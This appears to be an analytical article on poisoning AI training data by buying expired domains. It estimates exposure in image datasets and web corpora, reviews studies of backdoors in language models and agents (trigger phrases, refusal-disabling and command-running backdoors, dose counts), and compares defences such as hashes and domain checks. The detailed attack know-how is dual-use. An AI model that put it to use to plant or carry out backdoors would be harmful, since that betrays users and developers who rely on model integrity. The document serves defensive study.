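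Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini and found that rewriting removed crude poison much better than it removed plausible falsehoods. Strings of random characters survived in only 1.2% of documents, while planted claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

### The same calculation for a re-registered domain

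A page on a re-registered domain would have a different value for every factor. It would also need an extra factor for the chance that Common Crawl visits it, because HALFLIFE starts from pages that Common Crawl has already visited.

| Condition | Comment on someone else's page | Page on a re-registered domain |
|---|---|---|
| The crawler visits the page | taken as given | unknown, and perhaps low after a series of failed visits |
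| The stranger can change the page | 3.4% | certain |
| Extraction keeps the text | 71.9% | probably higher, since it can be the page's main text |
| The filters keep the page | 5.5% | unknown |

The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends largely on the text around it. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, not much more than the 5.5% that passed with planted comments. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds did not significantly improve the result. A domain's holder writes the entire page, so they may not face the same limit.

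Exposure depends heavily on whether the crawler visits the buyer's domain. If extraction kept all of the buyer's text and 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, a 2% chance of a visit would match the 0.13% for comments. If a visit were certain, under the same assumptions, a page on the buyer's domain would be more than 50 times as likely to enter the corpus as a randomly chosen page in the comment estimate. This is only arithmetic on borrowed numbers, and nobody appears to have published an estimate for re-registered domains.

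A domain buyer has a better chance per page than someone who posts comments, but reaches far fewer pages. Domains in the autumn 2022 crawl averaged about 93 pages each. If 3.4% of the crawl's pages had comment sections, that would be about 107 million pages.

Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of Common Crawl's index for 84 cents, so it would cost little to produce part of the missing estimate by counting the previously crawled pages on domains that have since expired. To find out how often the crawler returns, a researcher could look in later crawls for domains known to have changed owners, without buying a domain or publishing anything on one.

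Even a good estimate for Common Crawl might not apply to the companies that train the largest models. Many run their own crawlers, and Graf and colleagues note that these may differ in which pages they visit, how often they return and what they filter out. A crawler that regularly revisited dead domains would pick up a new holder's pages sooner than one that stopped visiting them.

Exposure also varies by language. Carlini and colleagues calculate that one megabyte of planted text would be about 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl release. If the same megabyte passed the filters for CC-100, a multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl, it would be about 0.001% of the English part but 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. A few re-registered domains could therefore affect a small language's data much more than an average over the whole crawl suggests.

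### Planted text that reached a corpus

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced planted text from live websites into Common Crawl and then into a published corpus. The text came from tools that people use against AI companies' crawlers. Poison Fountain serves text and code with deliberate errors. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

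The researchers collected 173 possible locations of such tools from Reddit and kept eight that users had disclosed as serving generated content to the public. They then downloaded every copy that Common Crawl had saved from these eight and checked what each copy contained. Three of the locations had tool output in the archive. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl had saved 704 copies from them, with 564 distinct documents:

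| Source | Saved copies | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |

The other five had none for various reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, and another generated its text only in a visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saved the page without it. Controlling a website evidently doesn't guarantee that its text will enter the archive.

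Crawlers copy a limited number of pages even from a site that generates them endlessly. Common Crawl saved only about 85 pages a month from the endless Nepenthes maze. Two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, Iocaine, supplied 4,353 distinct documents, which the researchers counted separately because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed them. Carlini and colleagues warn that the buyer of an expired domain could in principle add any number of pages. However, the crawler's limits probably matter more than how many pages the buyer adds.

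Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the filters of three corpora and measured how much of each kind of text passed:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Text collected from Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Archived pages from the Nepenthes maze | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Archived pages from the blogger's tarpit | 69.1% | 63.6% | – |

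If FineWeb's and C4's filters kept only English pages, Poison Fountain's text did worse than ordinary English pages under FineWeb and about equally well under C4. Only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English, so on that assumption about 31% of the English pages passed FineWeb's filters and 54% passed C4's. Poison Fountain's text seems to do better under both only when it is compared with ordinary pages in all languages.

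The filters respond mainly to a page's form. In a hand check of Poison Fountain's output, about 70% of the text documents contained an error such as an invented fact or broken logic. The researchers found that none of the filters removed documents for that reason. When they rebuilt the blogger's tarpit with their own text, one small formatting change cut the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%, so a single survival rate for all planted pages would mean little.

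To see whether any of this text had reached a real corpus, the researchers searched FineWeb, which then included crawls up to June 2025. Of the three sources, only the Nepenthes maze had pages in Common Crawl by then. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls. Those crawls contained 36 pages from the maze, one of which was in FineWeb. Its text is nonsense made from fragments of real sentences, but FineWeb's language test rated it as English with 98.5% confidence. One page in 36 (2.8%) is close to the 3.0% that the rebuilt filters let through.

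This is direct evidence that a page wholly under one person's control can pass through both the crawl and the filters. It is weaker evidence about expired domains, because the tools' own developers run the three sources and none is known to be on a re-registered name. The crawler also had no long record of failed visits to these sources, which might count against a lapsed domain.

Other people also plant text for AI systems. Google scanned successive versions of the Common Crawl archive for instructions aimed at AI agents, programs that read web pages and act on a user's behalf. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), the malicious ones increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This relative increase doesn't show how common they are. The instructions are meant to influence an agent that visits the page, but a corpus built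 from the same crawls could also contain them.

### Search results read by AI agents

An expired domain can also reach an AI system through a search engine that still lists it. *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a count by AIR Security, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the problem. The company ran about 2,000 searches typical of AI assistants, examined about 6,500 websites from the results, and found 36 domains, or about 0.6%, that nobody had registered. Whoever bought one could post instructions there for an agent to read, and the damage would depend on the agent's permissions. AIR Security offers no evidence that anyone has exploited such domains on a large scale. Its count concerns retrieval, in which a system reads a page while working on a request, and does not measure the share of a training corpus that a buyer could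 change.

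## Can so small a share change a model?

In a test, replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's 408 million pictures often made the trained model misclassify an image the researchers had chosen. At 2023 prices, $1,000 would have bought about 200 times that many of the dataset's addresses. The share that can be bought is therefore large enough for at least some attacks, as long as people download the pictures after the purchase and don't filter out the replacements.

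### How many downloads a buyer would reach

Carlini and colleagues' logs from the expired domains they bought show how many downloads a buyer could have reached. For twelve months from August 2022, their server recorded the time of each request, the requested address and a scrambled form of the visitor's internet address. Each domain's home page offered to return the name to its former owner, but nobody got in touch.

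About 15 million requests arrived each month, or six a second. Many came from search engines and other crawlers with no interest in training data. The researchers' two conditions for counting a visitor as a real download had very different effects in CC-3M:

| Condition applied | Internet addresses | Image requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,401 | 51,000 |
| At least half of requests are for the dataset's images | 2,007 | 43,000 |
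| At least 90% of the images fetched | 70 | 32,000 |
| Both | 64 | 28,000 |

The 64 addresses that met both conditions are under 3% of the total but made more than half of the requests. These requests almost certainly came from real downloads, because the published lists are in random order and most visitors who downloaded Conceptual 12M requested its images in exactly that order. Some finished in a few hours and others took weeks.

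By this count, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month, PubFig 15 and LAION-400M 10. LAION-2B-en and FaceScrub each had at least seven downloads a month, COYO-700M five, and the remaining parts of LAION-5B four and two. Carlini and colleagues report more than 800 downloads across all the datasets over six months, and a malicious buyer could have poisoned any of those downloads. PubFig, from 2010, had three times as many downloads as COYO-700M, although they say newer datasets attract more.

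The true numbers are probably higher. The rule misses anyone who splits a download across several machines, or who pauses and resumes from another IP address, as some visitors did. In CC-3M, more than 1,900 addresses mostly requested listed images but fetched too few to meet the rule. If all of their requests were part of split downloads, the real total would be about 50% higher.

The rule also leaves out people who download only part of a dataset. This matters most for the largest datasets, which people rarely download whole. For example, nearly all the images in LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of visually appealing pictures, come from LAION-2B-en. People who download the selection request some of the same addresses as people who download all of LAION-2B-en, but too few to pass the 90% test.

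At ten downloads a month, someone who held LAION-400M domains for a year would reach at least 120 downloads. With a budget of $1,000, that is about $8 per download. But a download doesn't necessarily lead to a trained model, and the logs don't record what the visitors did with the pictures.

These figures date from 2022 and 2023, before LAION withdrew LAION-5B. People have gone on downloading such lists, and one project had tried 371.8 million DataComp addresses by April 2026. But a monthly rate can't be worked out from a single crawl, so the old counts remain a poor guide to how many people a buyer would reach today.

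### A thousand pictures in LAION-400M

Carlini and Terzis had earlier poisoned models trained on about three million captioned images, but they assumed that the attacker could write the captions, which the buyer of an expired domain can't do. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested whether replacing pictures alone was enough in LAION-400M, a dataset more than 100 times larger. They made the replacements only in their own copy, so nobody else received the replacement pictures.

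The model was a version of CLIP, whose training moves each picture's embedding closer to that of its caption. To classify a picture I, the model compares its embedding f(I) with the embedding g(k) of every possible label k and picks the closest:

label(I) = argmaxₖ cos(f(I), g(k)).

For the first goal, the researchers chose ten target labels from ImageNet, a standard set of 1,000 image classes. For the label "apple", they found 1,000 captions containing the word on domains that were for sale, and replaced the pictures with copies of a single unrelated one. Because the captions varied but all mentioned apples, training should lead the model to associate the picture with that label. They did the same for the other nine labels, each with its own picture. The domains needed for all ten would have cost no more than $1,000.

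The other goal was to make a safety filter block harmless images. The filter came with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, and blocks any picture whose CLIP embedding is too close to those of certain unsafe concepts. The researchers took ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions that LAION's list marks as unsafe. Again, the domains would have cost less than $1,000.

The researchers then trained one model on the altered dataset for 32 passes. It gave the intended wrong label for 60% of the misclassification targets, and 90% of the harmless pictures were classified as unsafe.

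Each target used 1,000 of the dataset's 408 million pictures, or 0.00025%. The paper's appendix gives 0.000025%, which is ten times too small. All 20 targets were in the same training run, so up to 20,000 pictures were replaced, or 0.005% of the data. The misclassification targets probably had little effect on one another because each had its own label. The ten pictures in the safety test all had the same kind of caption and may have reinforced each other. A run with a single target would have shown whether the others mattered, but training CLIP is expensive.

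The success rates are also imprecise because each goal had only ten targets. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, and nine out of ten with 55% to nearly 100%. These ranges assume that the targets are independent, which they may not be in a single model. The test is therefore good evidence that 1,000 pictures can be enough, though it is weak evidence of how often they are.

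### 250 documents in a language model

The clearest evidence on how much poisoned data is needed comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The backdoor in this study made a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read).

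The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, and used the same numbers for larger models and datasets. They then compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 indicated a working backdoor.

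The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% to 5% poison. At any point in training, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The number of poisoned examples was also the main factor when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

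These results cover simple behaviours in models much smaller than today's largest. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch, but they didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

### What survives further training

Several later studies tested whether the effect of planted text survives further training, with mixed results. Alongside their estimates for web comments, Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included planted text favouring one company over a competitor. They then measured how often each model preferred the planted answer. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate by 19 percentage points in the largest model, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. The smallest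 model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%, which suggests that bigger models are harder to influence in a lasting way.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite relation to model size. They tried to make an AI agent that works in a computer's command line run a command chosen by an attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the backdoor in their largest model, which had four billion parameters, still worked on 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a kind of file path that can occur in ordinary work. The backdoor worked less often in smaller models.

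That figure counts a request as a success if the command appeared in any of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. And 0.1% of the tokens meant about 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried smaller doses, usually with a trigger made of rare characters, which was much less effective even at 0.1%:

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Requests with a success in 32 attempts, after all training |
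|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | file path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | rare characters | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | file path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% |
| 4 billion | rare characters | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | rare characters | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 1.7 billion | rare characters | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | rare characters | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

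Each row comes from one training run, and repeat runs at 0.1% varied widely, so small differences mean little. But the attack failed completely in every run with 250 documents. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, who tested a simpler behaviour, did so before any further training, and used documents about eight times as long. In tokens, 250 of their documents are closer to 2,500 of Hu and colleagues' than to 250, and Hu and colleagues' attack with 2,500 documents achieved at most 1.4%.

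Whether later training removes a backdoor also seems to depend on the behaviour it triggers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) created a backdoor that worked on more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training then deactivated it. Preference data from the same collection left Hu and colleagues' backdoor essentially intact. A likely reason is that this data teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that switches refusals off but has little to do with which command an agent runs in a particular folder.

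### Counts and percentages

Suppose an attack needs k poisoned items, whatever the size of the dataset. The buyer then needs k/N of a dataset of N items, a share that shrinks as the dataset grows. The table below uses k = 1,000, from the LAION-400M test, and compares it with what $1,000 would have bought in 2023.

| Dataset | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 | 1,000 images as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
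| PubFig | 0.32% | 190 | 1.7% |
| CC-3M | 0.08% | 2,600 | 0.03% |
| LAION-400M | 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.00025% |
| COYO-700M | 0.10% | 747,000 | 0.00013% |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.01% | 232,000 | 0.00004% |

A buyer with $1,000 could get more than 200,000 images in LAION-2B-en but fewer than 1,000 in PubFig, even though PubFig has the highest percentage of exposed images in this table and LAION-2B-en the lowest. This comparison assumes that an attacker needs 1,000 images for every dataset, but Carlini and colleagues tested that number only on LAION-400M. A small dataset may well need fewer.

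Earlier results also suggest that the number of poisoned images needed grows more slowly than the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that attacks on uncurated data often had to poison about 0.01% of it, or 300 images out of three million. The same percentage of LAION-400M would be about 41,000 images, but 1,000 were enough for most targets.

A plausible explanation is that clean data contains nothing that would counteract the planted association. A trigger phrase made of random characters occurs nowhere else in the corpus, and neither does the one picture that the attacker wants the model to mislabel. Another billion ordinary examples therefore dilute the association only slightly. Larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the remaining dilution.

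This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different proportions of corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned fraction and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Cutting the poisoned fraction to a tenth divides the damage by 10ᵃ. The percentage is the right measure here, because every clean example helps to repair the harm. Models also tolerate a lot of random noise, so a buyer with 0.05% of a dataset's images could probably do little general damage.

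Fine-tuning experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) show that neither the number of poisoned examples nor their share always predicts whether an attack will work. The experiments tried to train a model to answer in German when the user gives a certain name. A model with eight billion parameters did not learn this from 5,000 poisoned examples alone, even with many more training steps, but adding clean examples made the backdoor appear. In a fixed set of 30,000 examples, success peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. An expired domain could supply only a far smaller share, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that clean data always weakens poison.

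There is no count of buyable documents in text corpora to compare with the 250. Graf and colleagues calculate that getting 250 comments into a corpus would require posting on between 100,000 and a million pages. Someone who buys an expired domain would probably need far fewer pages, as long as crawlers return to the domain.

### Filters, old copies and unsuitable captions

The LAION-400M test had no filtering step between replacing the pictures and training the model. Removing duplicate images would have discarded nearly all of the 1,000 identical copies. Scoring each picture against its caption again, as LAION did when it built the list, would probably have removed many of them too, since the picture had nothing to do with the captions. The 60% and 90% success rates therefore apply to people who download the list and train on the images without filtering them.

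Text filters would probably stop much of the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used, but not false statements in normal prose. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations between a user and an agent, while others stated the planted rule as a fact, in formats such as a forum answer or a change log. The plain statements were usually more effective after clean training, and they would also be harder to filter out.

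Some of the best-resourced developers may have downloaded their copies years ago, which would protect them from later domain purchases. The traffic logs count only new downloads, so they can't show what proportion of all users is protected this way. Newcomers aren't protected, and LAION-400M was still attracting at least ten of them a month. One affected download could also reach many people if the person who made it trained a model on the data and published it.

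A user who downloads a random tenth of LAION-400M would get about 100 of the 1,000 replaced pictures. The percentage of replaced pictures would stay the same, but the attack would be weaker if its strength depends on their number. A subset chosen by topic could instead keep most of them.

The captions are probably the strongest limit on a buyer's choice of target. Carlini and colleagues chose their ten labels because each appeared in at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains. The 60% success rate therefore applies to common words, and the paper doesn't say how many ImageNet classes would have qualified. If a buyer took the 204,000 cheapest images, a word would have to appear in about one caption in 200 to reach 1,000. Choosing domains by caption would turn up more, but a buyer targeting a rare subject, such as a particular person or product, might not find enough captions at any price. The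 test doesn't show whether 50 or 100 would be enough, because it used the same number for every target.

The harm in the successful tests is also limited. One picture gets the wrong label, a filter blocks a harmless image, or a model writes nonsense after a phrase that nobody types by accident. An attacker could use some of these effects, for instance to get a competitor's logo blocked as unsafe. The most dangerous behaviour in these studies, running an attacker's command on someone's computer, worked reliably only with hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents.

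### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for domains with both changed images and a new owner. They found a reseller's adverts in CC-3M but no sign of an attack in either dataset.

The result for CC-3M is fairly reassuring. The search covered only domains with more than ten images, but the domains that offered the most images for $1,000 averaged about 26 images each, so it should have covered most purchases by someone who wanted as many images as possible. It would have missed a buyer who picked small sites for their captions.

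The search of LAION-400M was much less complete, covering only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with modified images. If the researchers had checked 3,000 at random and found nothing malicious, up to 0.1% of the domains, or about 4,200, could still have been malicious at the usual 95% confidence level. An attack on the scale of their test would need no more than about 100. They did check the 700 domains with the most modified images, but those were probably large hosts that are still in business. A domain that a small buyer could afford held about 2,000 images and could easily have ranked below these.

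Both searches also depended on the registration records. Some of the LAION-400M records were redacted, and a name sold at auction before deletion keeps its old creation date. The LAION-400M search also relied on comparing embeddings, and someone can alter a picture while barely changing its embedding. The last LAION-400M download the researchers compared was from August 2022, so that search can't detect anything that happened later.

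## What reduces the exposure, and at what cost?

The surest protection against split-view poisoning is to compare every downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. For CC-3M, this would discard 1.8 million pictures, most of which probably changed for harmless reasons. Checking when each domain's current registration began is less thorough but discards far fewer pictures. The table compares these two measures with the main alternatives.

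| Measure | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a cryptographic hash | any change after the hashing | changes before the hashing | harmless edits fail too |
| Check a perceptual hash | crude replacements | pictures built to match the fingerprint | some lost data |
| Host the files | any change after the copying | changes before the copying | storage, and the right to copy |
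| Remove addresses on expired domains | later purchases of those domains | domains that already have a new holder | almost none |
| Repeat the removal every month | most later purchases | names sold before deletion | regular work for the maintainer |
| Reject domains registered after the collection date | most purchases, whenever they happened | names sold before deletion, and endings that publish no dates | sites whose owners lost and recovered their names |

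### How a hash check works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The check has four steps:

1. The dataset's makers download a picture xᵢ and calculate its hash, hᵢ = H(xᵢ).
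2. They publish hᵢ next to the picture's address and caption.
3. A user's program later downloads whatever the address returns, x′ᵢ, and calculates H(x′ᵢ).
4. The program keeps the file if H(x′ᵢ) = hᵢ and discards it otherwise.

The program has to hash the file as it arrives, because resizing it first would change the result.

Hashes for all 5.85 billion pairs in LAION-5B, at 32 bytes each, would take up about 190 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the images.

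A matching hash proves that the user has the same file that the dataset's makers hashed, but not that the file was good. If a stranger already held the domain when the makers computed the hash, the hash is of the stranger's picture, which will pass every later check.

Hashes added years after a dataset's release can't detect poisoning that happened before they were computed. Nobody kept the original files of LAION-400M, so its published hashes must come from a later download, and any image that had changed by then passes the check in its changed form. Hashing late also means that the check doesn't discard images for harmless changes made before then.

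The check also depends on the list being genuine, since anyone who can edit the published list can replace a hash as easily as an address. Carlini and colleagues assume that the list's makers are honest and give everyone the same version. They suggest keeping a public record of the addresses, captions and hashes, like the public logs of website security certificates. Users could then confirm that they had received the same list as everyone else, and outsiders could look for wrong captions or expired addresses.

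### What the check throws away

Only 1.1 million of CC-3M's 3.3 million pictures still matched their 2018 hashes in 2023. A strict hash check would have cut the dataset to a third of its original size, mostly by discarding pictures that still loaded. A buyer with $1,000 could have controlled about 2,600 addresses, so the check would have discarded roughly 700 changed pictures for each one the buyer could replace.

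The remaining third probably isn't a random sample either. If a photo service recompresses its whole collection, every picture fails the check, while pictures on an old site that nobody maintains still match. The check may therefore keep a larger share of pictures from neglected sites than from busy ones.

Exact hashes work even less well for other web content. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed*, which proposes a system for checking the outside files that websites load, cites a daily crawl of tens of thousands of domains in which only 3% of script addresses kept the same content. Browsers can already check scripts against hashes, but this is practical only for the few scripts that never change.

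### Hashes that tolerate small edits

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks, so a resized or recompressed copy gets the same or nearly the same value. A check that compares these hashes would keep many of the 1.8 million pictures that an exact check discards. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes with its list.

Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes to a picture, which also helps an attacker. The dataset's makers have to publish the hashes, and researchers have shown that people can alter a picture to match a chosen hash. The buyer of a domain could therefore prepare a harmful picture that passes the check. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would preserve more data but wouldn't meaningfully prevent the attack.

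That conclusion is right for a determined attacker, but perceptual hashes would still stop careless ones. The attacker in the 2023 study has little skill, and fooling the check takes some skill. Visual similarity was also enough to find the reseller's adverts in CC-3M, so perceptual hashes should keep out most accidental replacements, the only kind anyone has found so far.

### Who has adopted hashes

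When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only PubFig and FaceScrub published cryptographic hashes of their images, and few users benefited. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could verify the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so by default, but PubFig users had to run a separate program.

The researchers contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the image contents: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. COYO-700M had only perceptual hashes, and VGG Face had none. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset and published backup copies of the hashes for datasets where they had the original or near-original files.

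The img2dataset option could protect many people, because most downloaders use that tool. But users have to turn it on, and those who would rather have a more accurate model than a secure one have a reason not to. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional because many people have that preference.

Publicity alone evidently didn't make cryptographic hashes routine. Multimodal C4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELICS all came out in 2023, after the researchers had published the first version of their paper, and none included hashes.

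This count of adopters comes from the 2024 version of the paper, which doesn't cover DataComp CommonPool or Re-LAION-5B, or report how many people use the img2dataset option. The count is therefore weak evidence about practice in 2026. Anyone about to download a list can check whether it has a column of image hashes and whether the download settings verify them. The column's name isn't enough to confirm that the images were hashed. LAION-5B once came with a file of hashes that covered only the text of each address and caption, so they couldn't be used to detect a changed picture.

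Re-LAION-5B is LAION-5B with some links removed, so anyone with the image hashes for LAION-5B could match them to the remaining rows by URL, whether or not Re-LAION-5B includes its own hashes.

### Is this only a missing precaution?

The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack seems to work only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent", and therefore exposes no fundamental flaw in established security methods. They also wanted more discussion of how to stop such attacks at scale, including how to tell trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones.

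Carlini and colleagues accepted the description but replied that it applied to "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Programmers have long known how to prevent it, but the attacks still matter because many sites don't take the precaution.

"Every" goes further than the paper's evidence, which covers thirteen datasets. Still, none of the eleven with more than a million addresses had cryptographic hashes of its images when the researchers first examined it. The comparison with SQL injection is imperfect, because preventing that attack takes a programmer very little effort, whereas checking hashes would have lost CC-3M's users two thirds of their data. The researchers make this point when they explain why dataset makers may not force users to check hashes. The reviewers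 were right that the remedy is well known, but the loss of data makes it hard to call standard for web images. Their question about telling good edits from bad ones is therefore the more useful of the two, since a defence that kept more of the data would have to do that.

### Hosting the files

A dataset's makers can avoid the problem by distributing the pictures themselves, as Meyer and colleagues do with Public Domain 12M.

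The makers could host copies of the images because they selected only those marked as public domain or released under a licence that waives all rights. They collected 38 million addresses, mainly from museums, libraries, archives and Wikimedia Commons, and spread the downloads over two months to avoid overloading the hosts. For Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist, they waited two weeks between recording an image's details and copying it, which gave volunteers time to remove bad uploads. Such a delay matters more for a hosted dataset because any bad image stays in the saved copy.

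Hosting moves bandwidth costs from the original websites to the dataset's makers. Meyer and colleagues count this as an advantage, because repeated scraping can discourage public institutions from putting their collections online. The makers also have to handle removals. When someone flags a picture, the platform hides it until a reviewer restores it or replaces it with a similar one, and a log records the change. If the dataset is only a list of links, a website's owner can withdraw a picture from future downloads without asking anyone.

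The main drawback is the limit on what the dataset can contain. Public Domain 12M is about 3% of the size of LAION-400M, and its makers acknowledge that digitised public-domain material leans towards older and Western subjects. Creative Commons licences allow larger hosted collections, such as the 100 million items of YFCC100M, but many of these licences require attribution or the same terms for derived works. It is unclear how a trained model could meet those conditions. LAION-5B's makers have no licence to redistribute most of its pictures.

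Meyer and colleagues also had a model write a new caption for each picture, to protect privacy and improve quality. Writing captions after the download could weaken split-view poisoning too. The attack on LAION-400M paired an unrelated picture with captions about apples, and a new caption would describe the picture itself. But captioning about 29 million pictures took eight graphics processors 18 days, so the same machines would need around 250 days for LAION-400M. New captions would also leave the substituted pictures in the dataset, and an attacker might design pictures that mislead the captioning model.

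### Removing expired domains

A dataset's makers could also look up every domain and delete the rows whose domains no longer exist. In 2022 this would have removed about 34,000 rows from CC-3M and 2.9 million from LAION-400M. Users would have lost only rows whose addresses already returned nothing.

Dataset makers have to test for dead domains and remove them from the list before somebody buys them. A user who runs the same test just before downloading gains no protection, because it removes only addresses that would fail anyway. The makers should also keep a removed domain off the list if it starts working again, because it may have a new owner.

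People who already have the old list would still request the addresses deleted from it. A separate file of removed domains could solve this if the download tool fetched the latest version of that file before each run.

A single clean-up soon goes out of date. The operator of Maven Central, a repository of Java software, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts linked to expired domains. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues still found new software there under names whose domains had lapsed or changed hands, some of it from 2026.

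PyPI, the Python package repository, regularly checks for a similar problem. According to its *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), somebody took over at least one Python project's account in 2022 by buying an expired email domain and resetting the password. Once a domain enters redemption, which happens before a stranger can buy it, PyPI now stops treating its email addresses as verified and no longer sends password resets to them.

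Between early June and mid-August 2025, PyPI withdrew verification from more than 1,800 email addresses, apparently including about 1,500 in the first batch. Most of the work was therefore clearing a backlog from earlier years, and the same would probably be true of an old image dataset. But PyPI's changes take effect at once because it controls its own account records, while a dataset's makers can't update copies that other people have already saved.

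A monthly lookup would also be frequent enough to catch .com names that go through the full deletion process. Quarterly checks could miss a name that is deleted and re-registered by a new holder between checks.

Dataset makers who can't check domains every month could instead check them around the anniversaries of their registration, as Thottungal Valapu and colleagues suggest. They found that domains tend to lapse just after a whole number of years since registration, most often after the first. For a .com name, the check would have to come some weeks after the anniversary, because the name can keep working during the registrar's grace period.

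The researchers' preferred solution is to verify control of a domain every time somebody relies on it. Failing that, they recommend an expiry date, like those on website security certificates, which an industry rule will limit to 47 days by 2029. A dataset's download tool could similarly reject any list more than a few months old and require a freshly checked one.

### Rejecting recent registrations

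A registration-date check can catch a domain that has already changed hands. Suppose the cyclist first registered example.com in 2015 and a dataset's makers collected the photograph in 2021. The registration then expires on 1 March 2026, the registrar deletes the name on 13 April, and a stranger registers it on 18 May. Three checks that spring would find the following:

| Date of check | DNS lookup | Creation date in the registration record |
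|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2026 | resolves | 2015 |
| 1 May 2026 | NXDOMAIN | 2015 |
| 1 June 2026 | resolves | 18 May 2026 |

A fresh DNS lookup on 1 June finds nothing wrong because the stranger has put the name back into service. But the domain's creation date is five years later than the photograph, so the makers must have collected the photograph under an earlier registration. A program that compares the two dates would skip the address. The CC-3M domain that returned adverts is a real example. It answered every image request, but its purchase date was later than the dataset's.

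*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* tests how often a similar rule for websites would block legitimate domains, using the links on 85 home pages in ten Common Crawl releases over about a year. Forty-five of the pages never linked to a more recently registered domain. Most of the others added such a link only occasionally, for example when the US Postal Service linked to a new site for parcel lockers. One long-running blog linked to so many different sites that the rule would have needed constant adjustment.

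The rule should cause fewer false alarms for a dataset than for a website. A website can link to a domain that has just been registered for the first time, but every domain in a published dataset already existed when the makers collected the pictures. False alarms should therefore come mainly from owners who lost a domain and registered it again.

In the CC-3M search by Carlini and colleagues, only three domains with more than ten images had both changed pictures and a recent registration. Discarding changed pictures only on recently registered domains would have affected those three and an unknown number of smaller domains, while an exact hash check would have discarded 1.8 million pictures.

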